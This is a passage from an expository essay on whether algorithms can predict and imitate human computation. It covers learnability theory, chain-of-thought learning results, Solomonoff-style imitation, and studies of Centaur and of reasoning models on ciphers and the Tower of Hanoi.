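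Shane Legg proved in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that for any algorithm that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every digit. A program can generate this sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the digits so far and writing down the opposite of its prediction. No algorithm can therefore predict every computable sequence. The program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so the sequence is not much more complex than the predictor. Legg concluded that an algorithm able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. Some other predictor can get each of these sequences right, for example by running the program that generates it.

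By Lewis and Richardson's reasoning, a person with a pencil can't use this method against a large language model, because she can't finish repeating the model's computation. A transformer does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the largest model in He and colleagues' experiments, with 32 billion parameters, does about 64 billion operations per token. At one operation per second, a single token would take her 222 working lives.

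A person with a computer and a copy of the model can, in seconds, run it on the text so far, see which word it gives the highest probability, and write a different one. If she has to choose between two words and always picks the less likely, the model can't give her choice a probability above one half. Its log loss is then at least one bit per choice, the same as if she had flipped a coin, even though her algorithm is fully known. If she can pick the least likely of 100,000 words, the loss is at least 16.6 bits each time.

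A person may not need a copy of a language model to make her next word hard for it to predict. The model does an enormous amount of arithmetic for each word, but its layers limit how many steps it can do in sequence. A person with paper can do hundreds of small steps one after another. If she lets the final order of five shuffled cups determine her next word, a model like those He and colleagues tested will probably be unable to predict it reliably, unless it can write out the shuffles first.

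Extra time helps the model predict someone who is following the cups, and also someone who is running the model itself for a single pass per word. If its developers let it write notes before predicting, it could in principle simulate its own single pass, work out what output she will get, and predict that she will choose something else. She could then defeat this slower version by running it too, including the notes, if she had time to finish before writing her word.

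## Learning an algorithm from records of people using it

A predictor often doesn't know which algorithm people are following and has to infer it from records of what they wrote. Outcome data contain only the question and the final answer, such as "4,738 × 6,295 = 29,825,710". Step data also contain the intermediate steps, such as the four rows of a long multiplication.

### How many examples are enough

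Suppose a clerk answers questions by following a program of at most 1,000 bits and never makes a mistake. A learner sees randomly chosen questions with her answers, then picks any program of at most 1,000 bits that gives the same answers to those questions.

Call a program bad if it disagrees with the clerk on more than 1 per cent of questions. The chance that a bad program matches her on *m* random questions is less than 0.99ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−*m*/100). There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of at most 1,000 bits, so the chance that any bad program matches her on every example is less than

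2¹⁰⁰¹ × e^(−*m*/100).

This falls below 1 per cent once *m* reaches 100 × (1,001 × ln 2 + ln 100), or 69,845, so about 70,000 examples are enough for 99 per cent accuracy with 99 per cent confidence. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the bound with an extra factor of 2, or about 140,000 examples, but this simple argument doesn't need that factor.

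The calculation does not depend on the number of possible questions or the program's running time. Each extra bit of program adds only about 69 examples to the number needed. A thousand bits is enough to specify a Turing machine with 41 states and 123 rules.

### Finding the program

The most direct learner would try every program. There are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs, so trying them all would take about 10²⁸³ seconds, even at a billion billion per second. The learner would also have to set a time limit for each one, because some never stop.

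Faster methods exist for many kinds of program, but cryptography gives strong reasons to doubt that one works for all of them. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, point out that pseudorandom functions lead directly to learning problems that are too hard to solve efficiently. Anyone with such a function's short secret key can compute it quickly, but without the key no efficient method can distinguish its outputs from coin flips, however many examples it has. An efficient learner without the key therefore cannot predict new outputs noticeably better than chance, because its predictions could be used to distinguish them from coin flips.

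Suppose the clerk has memorised a random 256-bit secret. She writes it in front of each short question, computes the SHA-256 hash of the combined text, and answers "yes" if the first bit is 1. In a programming language with a built-in routine for SHA-256, her program could fit into 1,000 bits. At the pace of Shirriff's first round, the 64 rounds would take her about 18 hours by hand. In principle, 70,000 of her answers contain enough information to predict nearly all the others, but nobody knows how to predict the next one better than a coin flip without trying an impossible number of secrets. People can therefore execute algorithms that nobody knows how to learn from their answers.

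Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant based a well-known version of this argument on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An attacker can make examples by encrypting messages he knows. A learner that could work out the decryption program from these examples would break the cipher. As Joshi and colleagues explain, the result holds even for functions in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. If breaking the RSA cipher is hard, no efficient learner can beat guessing by a fixed margin on all of these functions. So a transformer might be able to compute a function in a single pass and still have no efficient way to learn it from answers.

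These results all depend on unproven assumptions. If P equalled NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, an efficient learner would exist, because a fast program can be checked quickly against examples. "Efficient" here describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, so the theorems don't give the exact amount of computation needed to learn a 1,000-bit program. They also rule out only a learner that succeeds with every program. Long multiplication, unlike a cipher, wasn't designed to hide how it works, so it may be much easier to learn.

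### Answers with and without working

A simpler example shows how much the intermediate steps can help. Suppose a woman looks at rows of 20 random bits and reports whether the number of 1s in positions 3, 8 and 15 is odd. The learner doesn't know which positions she uses, and there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets.

If she writes a running total after each bit, with 0 for even and 1 for odd, the total changes at position 8 whenever the bit there is 1, but never changes at position 9. The learner can therefore work out separately for each position whether she counts it, as soon as it has seen a 1 there. After eleven rows, the learner has a 99 per cent chance of having seen a 1 in every position.

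Her final answers alone also contain enough information. Any wrong set of positions gives the right answer on exactly half of all possible rows, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 27 rows, the chance that any wrong set is left is below 1 per cent.

But these answers don't help a learner that improves by small adjustments. If it has found positions 3 and 8 but not 15, it is still right exactly half the time, the same as if it had found none. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, cites proofs that variants of gradient descent, the method used to train language models, need on the order of 2ⁿ steps to learn such a rule on *n* bits. That is about a million steps for 20 bits, which a computer can manage, but about 10³⁰ for 100 bits.

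Linear algebra solves the same problem easily. Each row and its answer form an equation with 20 unknowns, each of which is 1 if the woman uses that position and 0 if she doesn't. Solving 27 equations takes fewer than 11,000 additions of single bits, so a person could do it on paper in about three hours. However, the learner has to know what kind of rule it is looking for, and the answers have to be correct. If one answer in ten is wrong, a batch of 20 equations is free of errors 12 per cent of the time, and the learner can keep trying new batches. With 200 bits, it would need 200 correct equations, and the chance that a batch has no errors is less than one in a billion.

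There are also cases between full working and none. The woman might write down her running total only now and then:

| When she writes the total | Stretches to work out | Possible sets of positions in each |
|---|---|---|
| After every bit | 20 | 2 |
| After every 5 bits | 4 | 32 |
| After every 10 bits | 2 | 1,024 |
| Only at the end | 1 | 1,048,576 |

Malach proves that if each written step may combine up to *k* bits, the record gets shorter by a factor of about *k*, but the computation needed to learn from it with gradient-based methods grows exponentially with *k*. So leaving out every second step may do little harm, while leaving out nineteen of every twenty can make the algorithm very hard to learn.

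### Learning from complete working

Malach's main theorem is that a very simple model can learn any function a Turing machine can compute efficiently, given a suitable set of step records. The model scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the earlier tokens, then writes the one with the highest score. It cannot determine in one step whether exactly one of two bits is 1, but if it writes out intermediate results and reads them back, it can reproduce a large circuit one gate at a time.

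The proof treats each step as a separate learning problem. If the working has 1,000 steps and the learner may get 1 per cent of cases wrong, it can aim for an error rate of 1 in 100,000 at each step. If it makes no mistakes when given the correct earlier steps, it also makes none when it continues from its own steps.

The theorem assumes that the records are complete and free of mistakes, and that their steps suit the model. In effect, someone who already knows the function has to turn it into a circuit and write down the output of every gate. The model has separate weights for each step, so it needs more examples as the number of steps grows. Malach acknowledges that such long records may be hard or impossible to obtain.

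Malach also trained a small network, without a transformer's attention mechanism, to multiply four-digit numbers using records that spelled out the whole procedure. The training data covered three quarters of all possible pairs, and the network got 96.9 per cent of a sample of the remaining pairs exactly right. Malach quotes results from another paper in which GPT-4, without this special training, got 5.3 per cent right. This is good evidence that detailed working helps. It doesn't show that the network could multiply longer numbers, which its fixed window would have prevented it from processing.

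Joshi and colleagues removed the need for separate weights by applying the same rule at every step, as a Turing machine or a transformer does. In their version, each token of the working records one step of the machine, much as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. The learner uses the earlier tokens to work out which symbol the machine was scanning, then enters what the machine did next in a rule table.

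For the machine that adds 1, a single record of a run on 1011 gives the learner two of the three rules. The third rule, for a blank square, is used only when every digit is a 1, which happens in one out of 1,024 random ten-bit rows. A learner that has never seen this rule used would be right on more than 99.9 per cent of random ten-bit rows, but might still fail on 1111111111.

Joshi and colleagues prove that this method learns any Turing machine in time polynomial in the number of steps the machine runs. The number of records needed depends on how many states the machine has, but not on how long it runs. For 41 states, the same counting argument as before gives about 68,000 records. The theorem assumes that every record comes from the same machine, contains no mistakes, and includes the state at every step.

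They also found very simple rules that are easy to learn from the intermediate steps but hard to learn from the final answers alone. One kind of rule takes a weighted sum of the last *d* bits and writes 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. When the learner sees every step, linear programming, a standard method, finds suitable weights. Under the same cryptographic assumptions as before, no efficient learner can succeed in every case if it sees only the bit written at the end of many steps.

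Step data can also reduce the number of examples needed. The figure of 70,000 comes from counting programs, but some families of rules can't be usefully counted. Statisticians measure such a family by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its rules can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Joshi and colleagues construct a family of dimension 10 for which a learner that sees only the answers after 1,000 steps, and has fewer than 5,000 examples, will probably be wrong at least a quarter of the time. With step data, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

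Neither theorem accounts for human error, but records of individual steps should help with that too. If a clerk makes one mistake per thousand steps and a single mistake ruins the result, 63 per cent of her answers to thousand-step problems will be wrong. Yet 99.9 per cent of her individual steps will be right, so a learner could collect every recorded use of a rule and take the majority result. Joshi and colleagues describe learning from records that no rule fits perfectly as a major challenge for their theory.

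### Working by different people

People often reach the same answer by different methods. One person squares 47 by multiplying 50 by 44 and adding 9, and another uses long multiplication. Joshi and colleagues proved in their 2026 paper that, under cryptographic assumptions, a learner may fail when it receives correct working from several sources, even if each source would be easy to learn from alone.

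The difficulty can arise with only two sources, even if every record is labelled with its source. Suppose the answers are yes or no. The first person's working would reveal her method on "no" questions, but on "yes" questions she always writes the same routine lines. For the second person it is the other way round. If the first person contributes only "yes" questions and the second only "no" questions, the learner gets correct working but learns nothing from it beyond the answers. It can learn to produce two solutions to a new question, one in each person's style, and one of them will usually be right, but it can't tell which.

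The second case is a random mixture of unlabelled records. The proof needs a number of sources that grows slowly with problem size, though Joshi and colleagues suspect that two are enough. Learning becomes easy again if someone picks out a modest number of records by one person. A learner can also succeed by choosing questions in rounds, focusing on those it still gets wrong, as long as all the working in a round comes from a single source.

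These are worst cases, and real people's methods don't combine this badly. But large collections of worked mathematics do mix styles. Joshi and colleagues mention MathInstruct, which combines 13 sets of solutions, some in words and some as computer programs. Similar questions can have either kind of solution, so you can't always predict the style from the question alone.

### Imitating any computable behaviour

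A learner with unlimited computing time could do without steps. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that considers every program at once. A program of length *L* bits starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more. The predictor takes a weighted average of the programs' probabilities for the next symbol. When the symbol appears, the predictor multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave the symbol, then rescales the weights, so programs that predict badly soon have little influence.

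Suppose a program of 1,000 bits gives the true probabilities. Because that program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the mixture gives any sequence at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the probability the program gives it. The mixture's total log loss can therefore exceed the program's by at most 1,000 bits, even if the sequence never ends. If the program predicts every symbol with certainty, a predictor that guesses by sampling from the mixture's probabilities will make at most 693 mistakes on average (1,000 × ln 2).

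This guarantee covers human behaviour if the human distribution is computable, but its usefulness depends on the length of the shortest program for that distribution. If that program is ten trillion bits long, the mixture could incur an extra bit of loss per word for the first ten trillion words. If the only program is a table with 10²²⁰⁰⁰ rows, the guarantee still holds but is useless in practice.

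An imitator has to act as well as predict, and its actions affect what it sees next. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda address this by letting the imitator ask the demonstrator, the person it is imitating, what she would do. The imitator keeps a set of leading models of her and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model gives "cup" 0.6 and "mug" 0.4, and another gives each 0.5. The imitator says "cup" with probability 0.5 and "mug" with probability 0.4, and asks her with the remaining probability of 0.1. If the true model of the demonstrator is among those it started with, it asks less and less often as the leading models' predictions converge.

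*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) extends Solomonoff's mixture to action in another way. Each program in the mixture generates a whole conversation, both the agent's part and the world's. The agent acts by sampling its next output from the mixture, but it updates the weights only on the world's part, because treating its own outputs as evidence could mislead it. Suppose two programs agree about everything the world does, but one predicts that the agent will say "cup" and the other "mug". If the agent says "cup" by chance and counts that as evidence, it becomes more likely to say "cup" next time, though it has learned nothing.

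The agent then needs some other way to learn what to say. Ortega proposes flipping a coin at every point where an action belongs, to decide whether the world supplies the action and the agent sees it, or the agent has to supply it. The agent can't tell beforehand which will happen, and the flip must not depend on the action the world would have supplied. The cases the agent sees are then representative of the cases in which it has to act.

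Under these conditions, Ortega proves that the total difference between the agent's probabilities and the world's has a finite limit. The agent makes at most 693 mistakes on average, however long it runs, if a 1,000-bit program generates everything the world writes, the right action is always certain, and the coin is fair. If the agent has to act nine times out of ten instead of half the time, the limit is nine times as high. Ortega also shows that one can teach the agent any computable behaviour with a suitable series of prompts and coin flips.

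The proof fails if the agent can recognise its own turns, or if certain cases tend to come up on the world's turns rather than the agent's. It therefore doesn't cover a student who sees only easy problems solved in class and gets only hard ones in the exam. It doesn't cover an ordinary language model either, because people wrote all its initial training text and it then has to write every reply itself.

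No computer can run these methods in their full form. Solomonoff's mixture includes programs that never produce their next symbol, and no algorithm can identify all of them. As with Chaitin's constant, a computer can only approach the mixture's probabilities from below. Ortega assumes that the agent can sample from the mixture, and cites Legg's result that any computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. The imitator that asks for help has the same problem if its models include every program.

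Limiting the length and running time of the programs would make the mixture computable, but with programs of up to 1,000 bits, the computer would again have to run about 2 × 10³⁰¹ of them. The cryptographic results suggest that no faster method could preserve the guarantee for every program. Using a short list of models would be practical, but the guarantees would then hold only if the list included the right one.

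### What people leave on record

Learning an algorithm from records that show every step is fast enough to be practical, but people seldom write down everything they do, and many records contain only results. A reader who looks up the logarithm of 10,037 in the Mathematical Tables Project's table sees the number but not the additions, checks or corrections that produced it.

When people do publish their working, they usually tidy it first. Someone factoring 22,499 by trial may divide by the 34 smallest primes before she tries 149, which works. In her written solution she puts only "22,499 = 149 × 151". Her search was a series of easy steps, but a model that learns from the solution has to produce 149 at once. Compilers of training data tidy the records further. Joshi and colleagues describe how the makers of NuminaMath-CoT collected solutions from school exercises, olympiads and online forums,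 then rewrote them in a uniform format. Reducing the mixture of styles should make the data easier to learn from, but it can't restore attempts that the original writers left out.

People do some steps in their heads without writing them down. When a person multiplies 4,738 by 5, she writes the digits 0, 9, 6 and 23 from right to left, and remembers carries of 4, 1 and 3. In Turing's terms, each carry is part of her state of mind, and the method of Joshi and colleagues (2026) requires every record to include that state. A learner can easily fill this gap, because it can work out each carry from the digits to the right. But if she multiplies two four-digit numbers in her head, column by column, and writes only the answer, a digit near the middle depends on four products and a carry, none of which she has written down. Joshi and colleagues' paper leaves open how many steps can be missing before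 learning becomes hard.

Records of work done with tools can leave out even more. A person who needs 4,738 × 6,295 for a report will probably use a calculator and copy out 29,825,710. Even a perfect log of what the person did would show only that they pressed some keys and read the display, because the calculator carried out the algorithm. A programmer may run a program thirty times, changing it after each failure, and publish only the last version. A log of her keystrokes and the computer's output would be good step data for how she found the mistakes, but most published programs come without one.

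## How models trained on human data compare with people

Records of behaviour show people's limits only indirectly. Someone who forgets the fifth digit of a telephone number writes down a wrong digit, and a model trained on what she wrote might learn the limit on her memory or only the kind of mistake it caused.

### Ten million choices

The most direct test so far is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text. The collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Each text contains the instructions and then one participant's session, trial by trial. Many of the experiments are games in which the participant has to discover each slot machine's chance of paying out. Others test memory, including the digit-span test,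 in which people repeat lists of digits. The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They added new parameters equal to 0.15 per cent of the original total and trained only these to predict the participants' responses.

For each experiment, they held back a tenth of the participants and measured the model's average loss on those people's choices, in natural logarithms rather than bits. Centaur's loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a participant made, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment.

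Centaur also did well on some experiments it had not seen. Psych-101 includes a game about spaceships, and it could predict how people played the same game with a story about magic carpets. In a game with three slot machines, a number that never occurs in Psych-101, Centaur's loss was 0.42, against 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for the specialised model. It also predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although its training data excluded logical reasoning.

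Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. With enough adjustable parameters, a model less than a hundredth of Centaur's size matched their own copy of Centaur on new participants in experiments from the training data. But on 18 new experiments, only three of the fourteen beat the study's best model not trained on Psych-101. Training on people's choices therefore helps a great deal with the experiments in the training data, but much less reliably with others.

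### Two hundred and fifty-six digits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested whether Centaur shares limits that every person has. O'Grady (2025) reported for *Science* that critics objected to how many digits it could recall and how fast it could respond. According to a news article quoted in ArnoldIT's blog post *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven, and could respond in one millisecond when given a suitable prompt. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique of the Nature paper, attributes such implausible behaviour to the model's lack of the most basic constraints on human cognition.

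The memory result arises because Centaur receives the digits as text that stays in its input while it answers, so it can look back at any digit. Its training allowed inputs of about 32,000 tokens, and half of the sessions in Psych-101 have fewer than 4,200. A participant in a digit-span test sees or hears each digit once and then has to recall it from memory. Centaur's task is more like copying the list from paper, which almost anyone could do with 256 digits.

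*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that people and Centaur can't be compared directly because nobody has given people the text version of the experiments. It suggests giving participants exactly the text that Centaur receives. If they could scroll back through it, they would presumably have no trouble with 256 digits either.

It is harder to explain why Centaur's training on digit-span records did not prevent this. Suppose people get a particular digit right 60 per cent of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other nine digits. A model that gives the correct digit a 99 per cent probability has an average loss of 2.7, while one that gives it 60 per cent has a loss of 1.6. Training should therefore make the model predict forgetting. But a digit-span test usually stops soon after the participant starts to fail, so the records contain few very long lists. Training on them does not penalise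 perfect recall of 256 digits, and Llama could presumably copy long strings before it was trained on these records.

If this is right, Centaur should make humanlike mistakes on lists of eight or nine digits and then improve as the lists become much longer. An experimenter could test this by adding one digit at a time. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), another critique, recommends examining the training data carefully before interpreting such a model's performance, and the lengths of the lists in that data would be a good first thing to check.

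The result about reaction times is less informative. Binz and colleagues used nearly four million response times to test the idea that people take longer when they are less certain what to choose. Centaur's uncertainty about each choice accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in response times, against 75 per cent for Llama's and 77 per cent for the specialised models'. But a separate statistical formula converted the uncertainty into times, and Centaur itself does about the same amount of computation for an easy choice as for a hard one. The one-millisecond response was presumably a number Centaur wrote, because a model of its size can't process a prompt that fast. That number suggests that training on choices taught Centaur little about how long people need to make them.

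### Predicting one choice and making all of them

In most of these tests Centaur is a predictor. It receives the participant's actual choices on all earlier trials and predicts only the next one. An experimenter who wants a simulated participant needs an imitator, which has to continue from its own earlier choices.

Suppose a person chooses the left slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses the right one 50 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the same rule generates the choices, it never switches machines.

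Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a game with two machines. One paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these rates swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted other players' choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some of its 32 runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end. Llama adapted more normally. The benchmark in this game was a standard mathematical model of learning rather than human players, although people and animals are known to switch within several trials.

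The two groups disagree about another game in Psych-101, the horizon task, in which players have either one or six free choices between two slot machines. With six, people more often try the machine that looks worse, because what they learn may help them earn more later. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing by itself, earned 54.12 points on average to people's 52.78 and explored to a similar degree. They counted the scores as equivalent if they differed by less than three points, which is a generous margin because the standard deviation of people's scores was 2.9. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players chose the better machine, and found that Centaur did not reproduce the difference between having one choice and having six. Both results can be correct, since two players can earn similar totals in different ways. But the second matters more for simulation, because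 experimenters usually use the horizon task to study how behaviour differs between one choice and six.

Namazova and colleagues also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, and work out the current rule from being told whether each choice is right. The rule changes without warning. Although Centaur can recall 256 digits, it persisted with old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do.

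In Binz and colleagues' study, Centaur did reproduce the variety among human players, which is harder to do by accident. In a game that distinguishes players who plan ahead from those who just repeat rewarded choices, its runs included both types and mixtures of the two, as the human data did. A model that had learned only the average player would have produced none of this variety.

### What the model takes from the text

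Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur predicts choices without using the instructions. On the four tasks where it did best, they removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to answer J every time, or removed everything except the choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks after either of the first two changes, and on two of the four with only the choices. It did better with the original text in every case, but Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns and does not truly understand the instructions.

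The false order is a poor test of this because the rest of the text shows a participant who often presses other keys, so anyone trying to predict her should ignore the order too. Removing the instructions still leaves the feedback, such as how many points she would have won by choosing differently, and a reader could work out much of the task from that. The result with only the choices is better evidence. People tend to repeat or alternate their responses, and a model can predict quite well from these habits alone.

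Oh and Gobet tested the same suspicion on 27 experiments. They kept the participants' choices and the layout of the text, but replaced what the participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7 per cent of the models' gain from training and left them worse than chance. Losing information should only reduce models to chance, so the unfamiliar placeholders probably also disrupted their predictions. Even so, the result is strong evidence that past choices alone do not explain how well these models predict.

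### Ciphers and counting

A model that only imitates people's answers may not execute the algorithm that produced them. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested five language models of the time, including GPT-4, on simple procedures that a person could learn in a minute. One was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "Stay here!" into "Fgnl urer!".

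Someone who can decode a message by counting each letter back 13 places in the alphabet can decode a shift of 12 just as easily, but GPT-4 could not. It decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common in internet text, and less than 3 per cent of those with any other shift. Even with a shift of 13, its accuracy fell from 51 per cent when the answer was a likely sentence to 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. When counting the words in a list, the models often did best if the answer was a multiple of ten, because people write such numbers more often.

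McCoy and colleagues explain these results with Bayes' rule. A model's answer depends on both how well it fits the coded message and how common it is in ordinary text. In one test the correct answer was that some names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose the coded letters fitted "chanted" 50 times better, but "changed" was 100 times more likely in that sentence. The model would then favour "changed" by two to one. For someone who executes the algorithm, the letters rule out "changed", however common it is.

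The researchers mostly asked for the answer directly, so GPT-4 was in the position of a person who has to answer immediately without writing anything down. When they let it write out intermediate steps for the ciphers, it did much better, though common shifts and likely sentences were still easier. They also noticed informally that a version that could run code did much better on their tasks. They did not test people. They note that people also find familiar tasks and likely sentences easier, but expect the effect to be smaller because people can apply an explicit procedure. The models are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the explanation does not depend on them.

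### From a hundred steps to a million

Later studies let models write out their steps and measured how far they got. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles to "reasoning" models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models could write as much working as their limits allowed, but they could not run code. In the best-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks grew, even when the prompt included the algorithm.

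The fall looked like a sudden collapse, but each extra disk doubles the number of moves, and a steady rate of mistakes can look much the same. With one mistake per 500 moves, the formula for repeated steps gives:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 78% |
| 8 | 255 | 60% |
| 9 | 511 | 36% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 13% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 1.7% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.03% |

One mistake per 500 is at the low end of the range Panko reports for people doing mechanical work such as typing, so a careful person with paper might do no better. The Apple researchers did not test people on the puzzles.

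Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the longest answers would not fit within the models' output limits, and that a model could instead write a short program to solve the puzzle. He also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, have no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but his point about the river puzzle is correct. The point about programs is also fair, but it changes the question from whether a model can execute an algorithm to whether it knows one, since the computer executes the program.

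Neither objection explains all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a solvable river puzzle that takes only 11. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and the river puzzle is less common in that form, so the difference resembles the one between shifts of 13 and 12.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues separated execution from planning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one turn at a time and asked for a running total, so the models only had to work out the next addition. Models that were perfect on the first turn still began to fail after many turns, though larger models lasted longer. When the researchers deliberately put wrong totals into the record, models without a chain of thought made more new mistakes.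 One would expect this from a predictor, since a record full of errors suggests a careless author. Models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, and GPT-5 could complete more than a thousand steps in a single turn. Again the models had no code tool, and the study had no human comparison.

In the longest run, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). The puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Each request gave the model the rules and the current position, and asked for one move. Ordinary software discarded answers that looked malformed or rambling, repeated the request until one answer led by three votes, and put the new position in the next request. With these checks, the model completed the puzzle without a mistake.

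Voting explains most of this. If the model gets one answer in 500 wrong, its mistakes are independent, and its wrong answers to any given step are always the same, a wrong move gets three votes ahead about once in 124 million steps. The model then has a 99 per cent chance of getting every move right. This resembles the clerks who vote on every step, with software replacing their worksheets and supervisors. It also depends on someone dividing the work into steps beforehand. A person making one move per second would need 36 working days, without any checking.

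### Beating the people in the training data

A model can also do better than the people it learned from without any extra paper to work on. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, derives several ways this can happen. The simplest is by averaging out people's different mistakes. If many people guess the weight of an ox, the average guess is usually closer than a typical one, so a model that has learned to give the average will beat most of the people.

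Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed something similar with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained transformers on records of online games, including one trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, which is roughly beginner level. That model played at a level of about 1,500 when the researchers lowered its "temperature", which made it choose its most probable moves more often.

Suppose 40 per cent of weak players find the good move in some position, and 10 per cent choose each of six bad ones. An imitator that samples from these probabilities plays the good move 40 per cent of the time, but one that always chooses the most probable move plays it every time. Lowering the temperature therefore works like a vote among the players. It makes play worse where most players share a mistake, because the model then always makes that mistake. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500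 did not clearly outperform them, which the researchers attribute to less variety in the data.

A model also has an advantage over any one person because it learns from specialists in many fields. People mostly write about what they know, so a model that predicts the likely answer to each question will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. Cunningham notes that the effect reverses on subjects such as astrology, where the people who write most know least.

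A model may be able to answer a question that nobody in its training data could. Suppose a cake with icing and cherries costs £15. One customer knows that it costs £9 without the icing, and another that it costs £11 without the cherries. Neither can work out the price of a plain cake, but a model that has learned from both can infer that icing adds £6 and cherries £4, so a plain cake costs £5. Cunningham proves this for questions whose answers are sums of separate contributions, as these prices are. The result also requires both customers to record only what they know. If each had written down guesses about every cake, the model would learn the average of their guesses, and could be less accurate about a cake's price than the customer who had bought it.

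Cunningham adds two less certain possibilities. A model may be better than people at noticing certain patterns, such as a cycle in astronomical records that no astronomer has spotted. It may also learn judgements that people can make but can't explain. For example, a person may recognise a persuasive advertisement without being able to write one. A program that has learned that person's judgements can search thousands of candidates for one they would approve.

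How impressive it is for a model to outperform people depends on which people it is compared with. Cunningham distinguishes four standards, with the model doing better than a typical person, the average of everyone's answers, the best individual, or whoever is best on each question. Averaging and specialisation are enough to meet the first three. The chess model beat all the players it had learned from, but an ordinary club player could still have beaten it. In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no human could. That observation is now old, and developers have since relied much more on training that rewards good answers instead of imitation.

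### Models in place of participants

Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting anyone, for instance to find the design with the largest effect or to estimate how many participants a study needs. This requires the model to have the human limits that the experiment tests. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people remember a long list of digits better if she reads it to them in groups of three. If her simulated participants remember every digit either way, she will see no difference, and she may abandon a study that would have found one in people.

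A model trained on human data is likely to reproduce a human limit that often affects the recorded responses, because failing to reproduce it raises the model's loss. Many habits of choice are limits of this kind, such as repeating a response or avoiding a gamble. The model is less likely to reproduce limits on memory and time in conditions that the data don't cover. It may also lack abilities that nearly everyone has, such as noticing that a rule has changed.

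Improving a model's answers can make it a worse substitute for a human participant. An experimenter needs the whole human distribution, including the 60 per cent of weak players who miss the good move, and lowering the temperature removes those players' mistakes. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, which found that training a language model to be an assistant makes it behave less like people, across model families and sizes. A chatbot is therefore a poor choice for a simulated participant, even if it is better than the original model at other tasks.

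Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 comes mostly from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, leaves out experiments that don't translate into text, and contains little information about how participants differ. Running more simulations can't reveal how people outside that population would respond.

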